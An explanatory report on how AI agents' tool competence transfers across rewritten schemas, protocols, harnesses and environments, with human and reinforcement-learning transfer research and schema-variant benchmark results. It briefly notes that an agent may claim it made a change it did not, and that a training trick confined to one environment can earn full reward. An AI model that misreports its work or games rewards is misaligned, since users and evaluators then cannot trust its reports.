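# How far the tool skills of AI agents transfer across environments and protocols

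## What is tool competence, and what would it mean for it to transfer?

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop. It reads the situation, calls a tool, reads the result and continues until it has finished. A tool is software that the model can call by name, such as a database query, a web search or a command that edits a file. A language model on its own only produces text, but tools turn some of that text into changes to a calendar, a code base or a customer's order. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are agents that write and edit software.

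Developers train and test agents on tools with particular names, running in particular software. Customers then connect those agents to their own tools. Tool competence is the ability to pick a suitable tool, fill in its arguments correctly, use the result and stop at the right moment. Transfer is the effect of learning in one setting on performance in another. It is positive when performance improves and negative when it declines.

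### One pass through the loop

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer customers, and a customer asks to swap the blue bottle in order W1042 for a red one. The shop is invented, but it is modeled on the customer-service test in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024).

The program around the model sends it the customer's message, the shop's written rules and a tool schema, which is the description of the available tools: their names, purposes, arguments and argument types. One entry might look like this, in JSON, a common text format for structured data:

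```json
{
  "name": "change_order_item",
  "description": "Replace one item in an order that has not shipped.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string"},
      "old_item_id": {"type": "string"},
      "new_item_id": {"type": "string"}
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "old_item_id", "new_item_id"]
  }
}
```

Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model receives only the schema and, later, whatever the tool returns, and does not see the code behind this entry.

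The customer did not give any item numbers, so the model first calls another tool, `get_order`, and learns that the bottle is item B-17 and that the order has not shipped. A call to `get_product` returns the other colours and their numbers. Now the model can write the call that matters:

```json
{
  "name": "change_order_item",
  "arguments": {
    "order_id": "W1042",
    "old_item_id": "B-17",
    "new_item_id": "B-23"
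  }
}
```

This is a tool call, a structured request, and so far nothing in the shop has changed. The surrounding program runs the shop's code and hands back the result:

```json
{
  "order_id": "W1042",
  "status": "pending",
  "items": [{"item_id": "B-23", "colour": "red"}]
}
```

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in a working product. The program appends each call and its output to the earlier prompt and queries the model again, so the model works from the full history at each step. The turn ends when the model produces a message to the user instead of another call. In the bottle example, that message would confirm the red bottle. If red had sold out, the tool might have returned an error, and the agent would have had to offer another colour or leave the order alone.

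An agent can also say it made a change when it didn't. Yao and colleagues therefore compare the final state of the database with the one correct outcome, and separately check whether the agent gave the customer the necessary information. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise distinguishes between an agent saying it has booked a flight and the reservation actually existing.

### Environment, protocol, harness and training

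The environment is the system on which the agent acts, with its states, its rules and the observations it returns. Yao and colleagues write one step in it as (*s*, *a*) → (*s*′, *o*): an action *a* in state *s* produces a new state *s*′ and an observation *o*. The agent receives *o* but cannot observe *s* directly. In their shop, the code enforces some rules and returns an error when the agent breaks one. Other rules appear only in the written policy, and the code will carry out a forbidden action without warning. An agent new to the shop can therefore learn the coded rules from errors, but it has to read the policy to learn the others.

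The action space is everything the agent can do in the environment, however it is described. Putting a red bottle into order W1042 is the same action whatever the tool is called. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) stress in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* that a schema is one representation of an action space, and that many others would serve the same purpose.

A protocol is the agreed form in which models and tools exchange calls and results. In function calling, which OpenAI's *Function calling* documents, a developer usually sends the list of tools with the request, and the model answers with a tool's name and arguments. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets separate programs, called servers, offer tools to models. The harness asks a server for its list of tools and then calls them by name. MCP specifies the messages and the fields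 of a tool definition, but whoever writes the server chooses the names and descriptions and decides how to divide the work among tools. Two MCP servers for the same shop could therefore give a model quite different schemas.

The harness is the software around the model that supplies its prompt, tools, memory and control flow. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for the part that runs the loop, and calls the instructions and tool descriptions the scaffold, but it acknowledges that many people use "harness" for everything except the model. The broad sense is more useful for studying transfer because, as Anthropic points out, a test score always reflects both the model and the harness.

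Two kinds of further training turn a general language model into a better agent. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example transcripts by raising the probability of their text, including tool names and punctuation. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, and training raises the probability of those that earned a high reward. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines the aim as maximising *J*(θ) = E[*R*(trajectory)], the average reward *R* over the complete runs that a model with parameters θ produces. The formula includes no tool names, but every run takes place in a particular environment and through a particular schema, and a trick that works only there earns as much reward as a method that would work anywhere.

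### Five things that can change

The customer's wish for a red bottle can stay exactly the same while the agent's surroundings change in at least five ways.

The mildest change rewords and regroups the same tools. The shop could fold its order tools into one tool called `orders`, with an argument that selects the operation. It could also split the swap into several calls that open a change, fill in its fields and confirm it. Liu and colleagues count such schema variants as equivalent if their calls translate mechanically into the original actions and reach the same final states. The agent needs the same facts about the order and has to reach the same decision, so a fall in success comes from the form of the interface. The version with several calls does add some work, though, because the agent must carry an identifier from one call to the next.

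A new protocol tests whether the agent can express a familiar decision in another notation, but only if the model sees the new notation, which it may not. Bolin shows that Codex puts tools from an MCP server in the same list of function definitions as the built-in ones, and the visible trace of the protocol is a prefix on the tool's name. The notation changes far more when the agent types commands into a terminal or writes a short program instead of a JSON call. Protocols can also require the model to keep track of state. MCP has no protocol-level session, so a server that manages a shopping basket should return a basket number, which the model then has to repeat in later calls.

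A different harness may keep the same tools and notation but change the instructions, memory and error handling. For example, Codex compacts a conversation that has grown too long into a shorter list of items. Another harness might drop the oldest messages, so an agent that looked up item B-23 forty steps ago would have to look it up again. Changing the harness tests how much of the competence is in the model and how much depends on pairing the model with particular software.

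Suppose next that the shop withdraws `change_order_item` but keeps tools for cancelling and placing orders. The agent can still get the customer the red bottle, but it has to find another way to do so. Or suppose the shop adds sixty tools, several with similar names, so the hard part is selecting the right one. (OpenAI suggests starting a turn with fewer than 20 functions, as a soft limit.) A new set of tools therefore tests choice and planning as well as expression. It may also change the action space, which makes a lower score harder to interpret because the task may have become more difficult.

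The largest change replaces the whole environment. If the agent moves from the shop to an airline, a customer may still ask to change a purchase. But in the airline that Yao and colleagues simulate, the rules forbid changes to a basic economy ticket, and in one example the agent has to refuse and propose cancelling and rebooking. An agent that had only learned to respond to such requests by calling a tool that makes changes would break the rules. The states, observations and background knowledge are also new, so a failure here has many possible causes. Psychologists distinguish near transfer, between settings that share much, from far transfer, between settings that share little. A reworded schema is towards the near end of that scale, and a new environment is towards the far end.

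In practice, these changes tend to happen together. A company that moves its tools to an MCP server will often rename them and adopt a new harness in the same week. To find out which change lowered performance, a researcher has to vary one and hold the other four constant.

### Measuring transfer

*Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025), a survey, defines a generalizable agent as one that performs consistently well across instructions, tasks, environments and domains, especially those outside its fine-tuning data. This definition describes a level of performance, which a model could reach through its original training alone. Testing whether the effects of fine-tuning transfer therefore requires comparing the fine-tuned model with the model before fine-tuning.

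Xi and colleagues make that comparison with two quantities. The held-in gain is the improvement over the untrained baseline in the environment used for training. The held-out gain is the average improvement in environments kept out of training. Dividing the second by the first gives a transfer ratio:

transfer ratio = mean held-out gain ÷ held-in gain

Take an invented model that trains only in the shop. The scores are percentages of tasks completed.

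| Environment | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop (held-in) | 40 | 80 | +40 |
| Airline (held-out) | 30 | 38 | +8 |
| Calendar (held-out) | 50 | 56 | +6 |
| Web search (held-out) | 20 | 18 | −2 |

The mean held-out gain is (8 + 6 − 2) ÷ 3 = 4 points, and the transfer ratio is 4 ÷ 40 = 0.1. On average, each point gained in the shop came with a tenth of a point elsewhere, although web search got 2 points worse.

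The ratio can mislead when the held-in gain is small. Suppose a second model completed 88% of the shop's tasks before training and 90% after, and made the same gains as the first model everywhere else. Its ratio would be 4 ÷ 2 = 2, twenty times the first model's, only because it had less room to improve in the shop.

Sampling error makes the ratio even less reliable. With 100 test tasks per run, and treating the two runs as independent samples, the standard error of that 2-point gain is about 4.4 points. The true gain could easily be 10 points, which would make the ratio 0.4, or zero, which would leave it undefined. The ratio is also positive when training harms the model both in the training environment and elsewhere, because both gains are negative. A ratio is therefore worth quoting only alongside the two gains used to calculate it.

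Researchers can calculate transfer across the smaller changes in the same way, by training a model on one schema or in one harness and measuring the gain under another. A simpler method, which requires no training, is to run one finished model under two equivalent schemas and record the difference in performance, which Liu and colleagues call schema bias. Schema bias measures how robust the model's current competence is to a change of schema, while the held-out gain measures how far the benefit of a particular course of training transfers.

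### A reader of manuals or a creature of habit

There are two broad views of what an agent learns when it becomes good with tools. The first is that it learns a general skill of reading documentation and acting on it. A tool's schema is then a short manual, and a competent agent can work from one it has never seen. Advice to developers often assumes something like this. OpenAI recommends an "intern test", in which developers check whether a person could use the function correctly with only the information the model gets, and add whatever is missing. Ordinary use also gives this view some support. According to Anthropic, the vast majority of tool use involves tools that customers define themselves, and a model can hardly have practised on all of them. However, many of them must resemble tools it has practised on. A name like `get_order`, for example, follows conventions common in public code.

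On the other view, competence is largely a habit tied to familiar interfaces. The model handles certain names, argument patterns and sequences of calls easily because it has produced them so often, and its performance drops as the interface moves away from them. Some support for this view comes from the same companies. Anthropic publishes ready-made schemas for common operations such as editing files and running shell commands, and advises developers to prefer them because they are "trained-in". Anthropic says the model has learned from thousands of successful runs with those exact signatures, and calls them more reliably than an equivalent custom tool. OpenAI inserts tool definitions into the prompt in a syntax it has trained the model on.

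The two accounts make different predictions. If `change_order_item` is given a meaningless name such as `fn_1748c5` but keeps its complete description, an agent that reads the documentation should lose little, while one that relies on habit should do worse. If the tool keeps its familiar name but its documentation changes so that `new_item_id` takes a colour instead of a number, the first agent should adapt, while the second should keep sending an item number such as B-23. The accounts also differ about training. If the skill is general, practice in a few varied environments should strengthen an ability that the agent uses everywhere, so held-out performance should improve along with held-in performance, though by less. If the skill is habit, each new form will need its own practice.

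A real model may well combine some skill at reading tool documentation with a reliance on old patterns. It could read a schema carefully for a single call but fall back on those patterns over a long task, or it could learn tools from their documentation only when that documentation is written as JSON schemas. It is therefore useful to ask which changes of form the model can handle and how much its success rate drops.

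## What did earlier research on transfer find, in people and in learning machines?

Psychologists debated whether learning builds general skills or narrow habits long before AI agents existed. The doctrine of formal discipline, an old view of schooling, holds that study strengthens the mind as exercise strengthens a muscle, so working hard at Latin should make a pupil better at unrelated subjects. Taatgen (2013) traces the idea to Plato in *The Nature and Transfer of Cognitive Skills*. The American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested the doctrine in 1901.

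### Identical elements

Thorndike and Woodworth tested people on one task, trained them on a related one until they had clearly improved, and then repeated the first test. In one experiment, people practised marking every word on a printed page that contained both *e* and *s*, and were tested on other material before and after (Thorndike and Woodworth, 1901, *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*). Woodworth and Thorndike (1901) concluded from another part of the same work, which covered only six people, that improving one ability need not improve similar ones and may even harm them. Practice spread only where the two tasks had identical elements.

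Thorndike never made it clear what counts as an element. As the National Academies' *Transfer* points out, a researcher who infers from transfer that the tasks must have shared something is arguing in a circle. How similar two tasks look is also a poor guide to transfer, as two experiments in the same chapter illustrate. MacKay asked English–German bilinguals to say a sentence 12 times as fast as they could, and then to say it in the other language. They were just as fast in the second language, although the mouth movements were completely different. Logan and Klapp had people check sums with letters, such as whether A + 2 = D. At first each extra step through the alphabet added 486 milliseconds to the response time, but after 12 sessions of nearly 500 trials it added only 45. When the researchers switched to ten new letters, the time per step rose almost to its original level.

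MacKay's speakers could already pronounce both languages fluently, so repetition improved their grasp of what they were going to say, which was the same in both. Logan and Klapp's participants had switched from counting to remembering answers, and those answers did not help with other letters. Practice therefore transfers only when the new task uses what the practice improved.

In 1908 Charles Judd challenged Thorndike with an experiment that *Cognitive Psychology and Situated Learning* recounts. Boys threw darts at an underwater target, which was not where it appeared to be because water bends light. Judd explained refraction to half of them beforehand. At first the explanation made no significant difference, but when Judd changed the depth of the water, the boys who knew the principle adapted better. One could defend Thorndike by calling the principle an element, though this brings back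 the circular argument. A test at the original depth alone could not have told the two groups apart.

### Moving between text editors

The closest human parallel to giving an agent new tools is a mid-1980s experiment in which Singley and Anderson moved people from one text editor to another. They included it in a 1989 book on the transfer of cognitive skill. They treated skill as a set of production rules, "if–then" rules that each link a situation to an action. In *Skill Acquisition*, Anderson (1985) gives a general example, in which a user who wants to edit a manuscript works out the next correction and then makes it, and a specific one, in which a user who needs the substitution command types S.

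This made it possible to count elements in advance. According to the National Academies, Singley and Anderson wrote 107 rules that could simulate text editing in three programs. Some rules applied to all three programs, others to only one or two. Anderson acknowledges the danger of tailoring the rules to fit the results, and says he and Singley chose text editing because other researchers had already published similar analyses of it.

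Two of the programs, ED and EDT, were line editors, which show one line of text at a time and take typed commands. In ED, `s/is/was/p` replaces "is" with "was". The third, Emacs, shows a page of text and lets the user move a cursor around. The participants were secretarial students who could type well but had never used a text editor. They worked three hours a day for six days from 18-line printed pages, each marked with six corrections. One group used Emacs throughout. Two groups used a single line editor for four days before moving to Emacs, and two more used one line editor for two days and the other for the next two before moving to Emacs. A control group spent four days retyping an edited text before starting on Emacs.

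Singley and Anderson measured how much of the benefit of practice people kept when they switched:

transfer = (*T*<sub>new</sub> − *T*<sub>switch</sub>) ÷ (*T*<sub>new</sub> − *T*<sub>same</sub>) × 100%

Here *T*<sub>new</sub> is the time per correction for beginners on their first day with an editor, *T*<sub>switch</sub> is the time for people who have just switched from another editor, and *T*<sub>same</sub> is the time for people who have used only this one. Beginners on ED took 115 seconds, people who came to ED after two days of EDT took 46, and people on their third day of ED took 44. Transfer was therefore (115 − 46) ÷ (115 − 44), or 97%.

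Most of the learning was in planning what to do, and little was in typing. The table compares the observed transfer for the two planning stages with the overlap in rules, weighted by how often people needed each rule, and with the output of a later model by Taatgen.

| Planning stage | Switch | Observed | Predicted by shared rules | Taatgen's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the line | ED to EDT | 87% | 68% | 81% |
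| Finding the line | EDT to ED | 91% | 75% | 90% |
| Finding the line | Either to Emacs | 61% | 39% | 66% |
| Making the correction | ED to EDT | 105% | 90% | 90% |
| Making the correction | EDT to ED | 99% | 85% | 92% |
| Making the correction | Either to Emacs | 62% | 27% | 57% |

People who switched between the line editors kept nearly all their skill, even though the two programs had different command names and people typed different characters. They lost skill mainly in finding the line, where the procedures differed. ED users stepped through the text line by line, while EDT users searched for a string. Singley and Anderson could therefore predict where transfer would be high and where it would be lower, but not how much skill would carry over to Emacs, where people kept about twice as much as the shared rules implied.

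Taatgen argues that the rules are too large a unit. Deleting a line takes a period and a *d* in ED, a *d* in EDT and control-K in Emacs, but in his model the steps around the keystroke are the same in all three, so a learner who has mastered them only has to learn the new key. The model fits the table better, but it leaves out the control group, which Anderson reports gained nearly as much on Emacs as the people who had used line editors. Its members had probably learned to read the correction marks on the page. Taatgen's model assumes that reading a mark always takes the same time, so it may attribute some of the transfer to the wrong cause.

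Anderson also describes a test that comes close to changing what a familiar tool does. He and Singley built "Perverse Emacs", which kept Emacs's functions but assigned them to different keys. Control-D, which erased a letter in Emacs, moved the cursor down a line. People who switched to it after two days of ordinary Emacs were significantly slower than people who stayed with Emacs, but only on the first day after the switch. Even then they were much faster than they had been as beginners. When they went back to ordinary Emacs two days later, they picked up where they had left off.

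The same pattern seems to hold when the parts of a command are reordered. *Transfer between text editors* (1987) compared two screen editors that differed only in whether the user names the operation or the object first. A model based on production rules successfully predicted how long people would need to learn them. The order in which people learn tasks also matters, not only how much the tasks overlap. Tetzlaff (1987), in *Transfer of learning*, divided an editor's commands into four subsets, taught them to different groups in different orders, and found significant differences in performance.

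Practice on one task can also help little with another that uses the same facts differently. McKendree and Anderson gave people four days of practice at working out what expressions in the programming language LISP produce. Accuracy rose from 58% to 85%, and the average time fell from 18.2 seconds to 10. They also asked people to write expressions that would produce a given result, which requires the same knowledge of LISP, but accuracy on that task rose only from 71% to 74%. Anderson's explanation is that practice turns facts into rules for one particular use, and that the rules for reading an expression don't overlap with the rules for writing one.

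### When a hint is enough

In all these experiments, people knew they were using an editor or a programming language, and that their earlier practice was relevant. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, studied what happens when people have to notice the connection themselves. They used a problem about a doctor who wants to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also burn the healthy tissue in their path. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so they meet at the tumour.

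Some participants first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. A large force would set off mines on the roads, so the general sends small groups along different roads to arrive together. Pedone (2001) summarizes these experiments and a 1983 follow-up. About 10% of people found the converging-rays solution without any story, and about 30% found it after reading the story. When the experimenters suggested using the story, roughly another 50% found it. More than half of the people who could apply the story had therefore not done so on their own.

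Novick and Holyoak (1991) divide solving a problem by analogy into retrieving the earlier case, mapping it onto the new one and learning from the result. Comparing people's performance with and without a hint isolates retrieval, because people who get the hint learn that earlier information might help but still have to do the mapping themselves. The hint may also work partly by giving people a second try. Bauernschmidt repeated the 1980 experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and found that people did significantly better with a hint than without one. About a fifth of people still missed the solution after the hint, so retrieval isn't the only difficulty.

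People often use analogies without prompting when the connection is easier to see. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) cite studies in which beginners in statistics, programming and word processing used worked examples as guides, and say that such transfer is much rarer when the two problems come from different fields and look dissimilar. Charney and Reder, as reported by the National Academies, argue that knowing when to use a procedure is part of the skill. Training can make transfer even less likely if every exercise makes the right procedure obvious, because the learner never practises choosing it.

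### How far is far?

The fortress and tumour problems are far apart in subject, but participants met them close together in the same experiment, while people switched between the two line editors, which belong to the same subject, on different days. Barnett and Ceci's review, *When and where do we apply what we learn* (2002), argues that researchers had been comparing "apples and oranges" because they had not specified what was near and what was far. It proposes nine dimensions, of which three concern the content: what kind of skill people learned, what change in performance the researcher measures, and whether people have to recognize and recall the skill or only carry it out. The other six describe the context: the field of knowledge, the physical setting, the time that has passed, the purpose of the task, whether people work alone or with others, and the modality, such as writing or speech.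 Barnett and Ceci consider it misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer.

Researchers have looked hardest for far transfer in brain training. In one popular exercise, the *n*-back task, a person watches a series of items and says whether each one matches the item *n* places earlier. In 2008 Jaeggi and colleagues reported that practising it raised scores on a test of abstract reasoning. Taatgen, whose theory allows for such effects, notes that several attempts at replication failed and that a large study by Owen and colleagues found no transfer either. Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) pooled 145 comparisons from 87 publications on working memory training. People improved on tasks like the ones they had practised, but when the control group had also done some kind of training, there was no convincing evidence of gains in reasoning, reading comprehension or arithmetic.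 Sala and colleagues (2019) combined earlier meta-analyses of several kinds of cognitive training and found that the average far transfer was close to zero after they allowed for placebo effects and publication bias. These results give little support to the theory that exercise strengthens the mind like a muscle, at least for short courses of training.

Some researchers think the usual tests of transfer are too strict. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* describes a literature in which some authors find almost no transfer and others find it everywhere. Bransford and Schwartz (1999), in *Rethinking Transfer*, trace part of the disagreement to tests in which people must solve a new problem at once, with no chance to look anything up or try again. They would rather measure how well earlier learning prepares people to learn something new. In one of their examples, ten-year-olds and college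 students drew up plans to save the bald eagle, and both groups' plans were poor. But when asked what they would need to find out, the children mostly asked about individual eagles, while the students asked how eagles depend on their habitat. The students' education had helped them ask better questions even though it had not given them a good plan. The timing of the test also matters in the case of Perverse Emacs, where testing people only on the first day would have shown harm that had largely disappeared by the second.

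### Transfer in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning met the same problem of measurement. Before language models, a typical agent began with no knowledge at all and learned by trial and error to choose among a few fixed actions. Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, compare an agent that has trained on an earlier task with one that starts the new task from scratch, and list five measures:

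- the jumpstart, which is the difference in performance at the very beginning
- the difference in final performance, after both agents have stopped improving
- the difference in total reward over the whole of training
- the ratio of those two totals, which they call the transfer ratio (Xi and colleagues use the same name for a different quantity)
- the difference in the time the agents need to reach a chosen level of performance

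The jumpstart corresponds to the strict test that Bransford and Schwartz criticize, and the time to reach a given level is closer to the one they prefer. An agent can do well on one measure and badly on another. Taylor and Stone also ask whether to count the time spent on the earlier task. If an agent spends twenty hours on preparation and saves ten on the new task, the preparation saves time overall only if the agent needed it anyway or can use it again.

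Unlike people, these agents could not work out from a description that a new action was much like an old one. In Keepaway, a simulated football exercise that Stone and colleagues used, three players try to keep the ball from two opponents. The player with the ball can hold it or pass to either teammate. With four players against three, that player has more positions to track and can also pass to a third teammate. The old policy has no output for this pass, even though it is much like passing to the second teammate. Taylor and Stone describe methods in which a person supplies a mapping that links each new action and observation to an old one.

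Cobbe and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a smaller change. They built CoinRun, a game where a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so researchers can make thousands and keep some for testing. They trained agents on sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and success on new levels rose with the number of training levels. With fewer than 4,000, the agents did much better on the levels they had practised than on new ones, and some gap remained even at 16,000. In 2020 Cobbe and colleagues extended the work to 16 games and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. In many of the games, once the training set was large enough, adding more levels also improved performance on the training levels, which suggests that variety helped the agents learn the game better. In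 both studies, agents were tested on new levels of the same game they had trained on, with the same rules and controls.

### Three predictions for agents

The first prediction is that transfer between tools will depend mostly on the steps and decisions that two interfaces share, and less on how much they resemble each other. In the bottle shop, a new name for `change_order_item` should cause little trouble, like the change from ED to EDT. A set of tools that requires a different procedure should cause more, even if every name sounds familiar. The comparison with people is weak here because Singley and Anderson's participants had never used a text editor, so the researchers knew roughly what they had learned and when. A language model was trained on vast amounts of code and documentation, and nobody can list the rules it follows. Researchers can still count the steps, arguments and decisions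 that two interfaces share, provided they do so before seeing the results.

Varied training should widen transfer, but mainly to the kinds of change that the training included. An agent that has practised in a thousand shops with the same schema may cope well with a new shop but badly with a new schema. The evidence for this prediction comes more from machines than from people. The National Academies reported little evidence that varied practice helped people in situations very different from those they had practised. Cobbe and colleagues trained their agents from scratch, so a pretrained language model may need far fewer examples, or may gain less from each one.

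The third prediction is that a hint will eliminate some failures. A researcher could run the same task with and without a sentence saying that one of the tools can exchange items. If the agent succeeds only with the hint, it could already use the tool but had failed to recognize that it applied. But Gick and Holyoak's hint directed people to a story they remembered, whereas the agent has the tool's schema in its context throughout the task. The hint may also reveal part of the answer, such as which tool to choose. A useful control would be a sentence of similar length with no information about the tools.

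People also keep learning while researchers test them, which is how the users of Perverse Emacs recovered within a day. A model's parameters normally stay fixed while it works, so what it learns about a new tool lasts only while the relevant text remains in its context. Further training changes the parameters, but it can also erase earlier skills. McCloskey and Cohen (1989), in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, trained a small neural network to add one to a number and then to add two, and the second round of training quickly erased what it had learned in the first. Singley and Anderson's participants returned to ordinary Emacs without lasting harm, but a model trained heavily on one interface may do worse when it returns to an earlier one.

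## Does success survive when the same tools are described differently?

If transfer depends mostly on shared steps and decisions, an agent should handle a new tool name well and a new procedure less well. Rewriting the tool schema while keeping the task the same tests this directly. But a rewrite can change the schema's form, the information in it, or both. If the shop renames `change_order_item` to `swap_item` and keeps the description, the agent still has the same information, so a drop in success shows that it depended on the old form. If the shop publishes a description that wrongly limits the tool to shipped orders, a drop may only show that the agent relied on the false description.

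The 2024 benchmark RoTBench was an early test of how well models use tools under several levels of noise. According to Liu and colleagues, it corrupted the tool definitions, which can damage the information as well as the form. To test form alone, researchers need a rule for when two versions are equivalent. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) treats two wordings of a request as equivalent if they should leave the system in the same final state, such as a booked meeting, whatever steps the agent takes. Liu and colleagues apply a similar standard to schemas.

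### Nine ways to rewrite a schema

Liu and colleagues start from a native schema, *S*<sub>0</sub>, and apply operators, which are general ways of rewriting it. Each operator has several methods. Merging, for example, can group tools by topic or at random. A schema variant is therefore

*S*<sub>i</sub> = *O*(*m*, *S*<sub>0</sub>),

where *O* is the operator and *m* the method. To see three of the nine operators at work on the bottle order, suppose `change_order_item` has a fourth argument, `pay_with`, which is either `card` or `gift_card` and settles any difference in price.

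Merging gives the shop a single `orders` tool, with the operation as an argument:

```json
{
  "name": "orders",
  "arguments": {
    "operation": "change_order_item",
    "change_order_item::order_id": "W1042",
    "change_order_item::old_item_id": "B-17",
    "change_order_item::new_item_id": "B-23",
    "change_order_item::pay_with": "card"
  }
}
```

Splitting moves the value of an argument into the tool's name, so the shop has one tool for customers who pay by card and another for those who use a gift card:

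```json
{
  "name": "change_order_item__pay_with_card",
  "arguments": {
    "order_id": "W1042",
    "old_item_id": "B-17",
    "new_item_id": "B-23"
  }
}
```

A transaction spreads the action over several calls:

```text
begin_change_order_item()            returns txn_id "T-7"
set_change_order_item_order_id       txn_id "T-7", order_id "W1042"
set_change_order_item_old_item_id    txn_id "T-7", old_item_id "B-17"
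set_change_order_item_new_item_id    txn_id "T-7", new_item_id "B-23"
set_change_order_item_pay_with       txn_id "T-7", pay_with "card"
commit_change_order_item             txn_id "T-7"
```

The agent now has to make six calls instead of one and copy "T-7" into five of them. The order doesn't change until the last call.

The other six operators would change the tool as follows.

| Operator | Effect on `change_order_item` |
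|---|---|
| Nest arguments | Some or all of the arguments move inside one object, such as `options` |
| Rename | The name gains a prefix (`orders_change_order_item`) or becomes meaningless (`fn_1748c5`) |
| Strip descriptions | The descriptions disappear, but names and types stay |
| Reorder arguments | `new_item_id` comes before `order_id` |
| Reference resolution | The agent first sends "the blue bottle" to a lookup tool, then passes on the reference it gets back |
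| Schema discovery | The agent has to request the list of operations and their arguments before it can use any of them |

Liu and colleagues check every variant before they test a model on it. Each task has a known correct series of native actions, *a*\*. The operator translates *a*\* into the calls that a perfect agent would make under the new schema, τ<sub>i</sub>\*. A program runs those calls, and a decoder *D*<sub>i</sub> converts them back into native actions. The variant passes only if

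*D*<sub>i</sub>(τ<sub>i</sub>\*) = *a*\*

and the environment reaches the same state. In the shop, the six transaction calls would have to decode to one swap of B-17 for B-23. Roughly 50,000 of these checks turned up three programming errors before the experiments began and none afterwards.

The checks guarantee that both schemas allow the same actions, but one schema may still give a reader less information than the other. Stripping the descriptions removes information, and so does one form of merging.

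### A grid of models and schemas

The main experiment uses twelve simulated domains, including a thermostat, a car's navigation system and a calendar, with 168 operations across them. Of the 2,748 tasks, 585 need a single call, 1,747 need two to six independent calls, and 416 need three or four calls that build on each other. Each task is one user request. A language model rewrote the requests to sound natural and added irrelevant remarks, so their median length is 80 words. A task counts as a success only if the agent carries out exactly the right native actions. If a call does not fit the schema, the environment returns an error and the agent can try again.

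Liu and colleagues ran nine open-weight (downloadable) models with 4 to 35 billion parameters on the native schema and 31 variants. They ran two closed models, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, on 13 of the 32 schemas. Success rates ranged from 0% to 97%. That range reflects differences between models as well as schemas, but a single model's results can span most of it. Gemma-4-12B completed 79% of the tasks with the native schema and none when each domain's tools were merged into one. Chance explains little of this, since repeated runs of two models varied by less than a percentage point.

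Changing how a single tool was presented did little harm. Nesting the arguments, reordering them or removing the descriptions moved each open-weight model's score by at most 4 points. Using meaningless names such as `fn_1748c5`, with the descriptions intact, lowered the scores of eight of the nine models by no more than 3 points, which suggests that most of the models could work from the descriptions on this test. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, which fell from 54% to 27%. The 14-billion-parameter version lost 3 points and the 32-billion-parameter version lost nothing.

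Splitting tools was also fairly harmless, even when it produced more than ten times as many, but Liu and colleagues report a median loss of 19 points from merging all the tools in a domain. Their model-by-model results give a median of 17. The size of the loss depends on how the merged tool takes its arguments. In the flat form, shown above for the shop, each argument is labeled with the name of its operation. The nested form has an `operation` and one shared `arguments` object. The union form has a separate object for each operation, and the agent chooses an operation by filling in its object.

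| Model | Native success | Flat merge | Nested merge | Union merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | −17 | −19 | −36 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 77% | −22 | −41 | −39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76% | −1 | −33 | −22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | −5 | −28 | −24 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77% | −41 | −45 | −74 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 77% | −70 | −73 | −74 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 79% | −79 | −55 | −3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84% | −1 | −64 | −2 |
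| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 83% | −4 | −61 | −6 |

No form worked well for every model. Gemma-4-12B failed completely with the flat form but lost only 3 points with the union form, while Qwen3-4B did worst with the union form. The scores of the two Qwen3.5 models, the newest in the table, barely changed with a flat or union merge but fell by more than 60 points with the nested form.

The nested result may overstate how much even newer models depend on form, because some of the loss may come from missing information. In the published listing, the shared object contains the arguments of every operation in the domain without showing which operation uses which. A shop's object would list `order_id`, `old_item_id`, `delivery_date` and `refund_reason` together, and the agent would have to guess which ones a swap needs. Nesting the arguments of an ordinary, unmerged tool lowered scores by at most 4 points,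 so nesting alone is unlikely to be the problem. MCP calls also consist of a name and an object of arguments, but an MCP server publishes a separate argument schema for each tool, so the result doesn't imply that models will struggle with MCP.

Success also depends on which operations are grouped into the same tool. Liu and colleagues merged all 168 operations into twelve tools in different ways, always with the flat form. With neutral tool names such as `group_01`, Llama-3.1-8B completed 60% of the tasks when each tool covered one domain and 14% when the groups were random. Grouping by domain helped seven of the eight models in this comparison by 6 to 46 points. Giving the groups meaningful names added at most 10 points. Schemas that mixed all three argument forms usually scored below the average of schemas that used one form throughout.

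Most of the older models did worst when one action required several dependent calls. Qwen3-4B fell from 77% to 28% with transactions and to 7% with schema discovery. Six of the seven older models scored between 3% and 29% with schema discovery, while the two Qwen3.5 models scored between 75% and 84% on these multi-call schemas. This fits the prediction that changing a tool's procedure lowers success more than changing its name. But reference resolution also adds a call, and the models that managed the extra lookup did as well as before or better.

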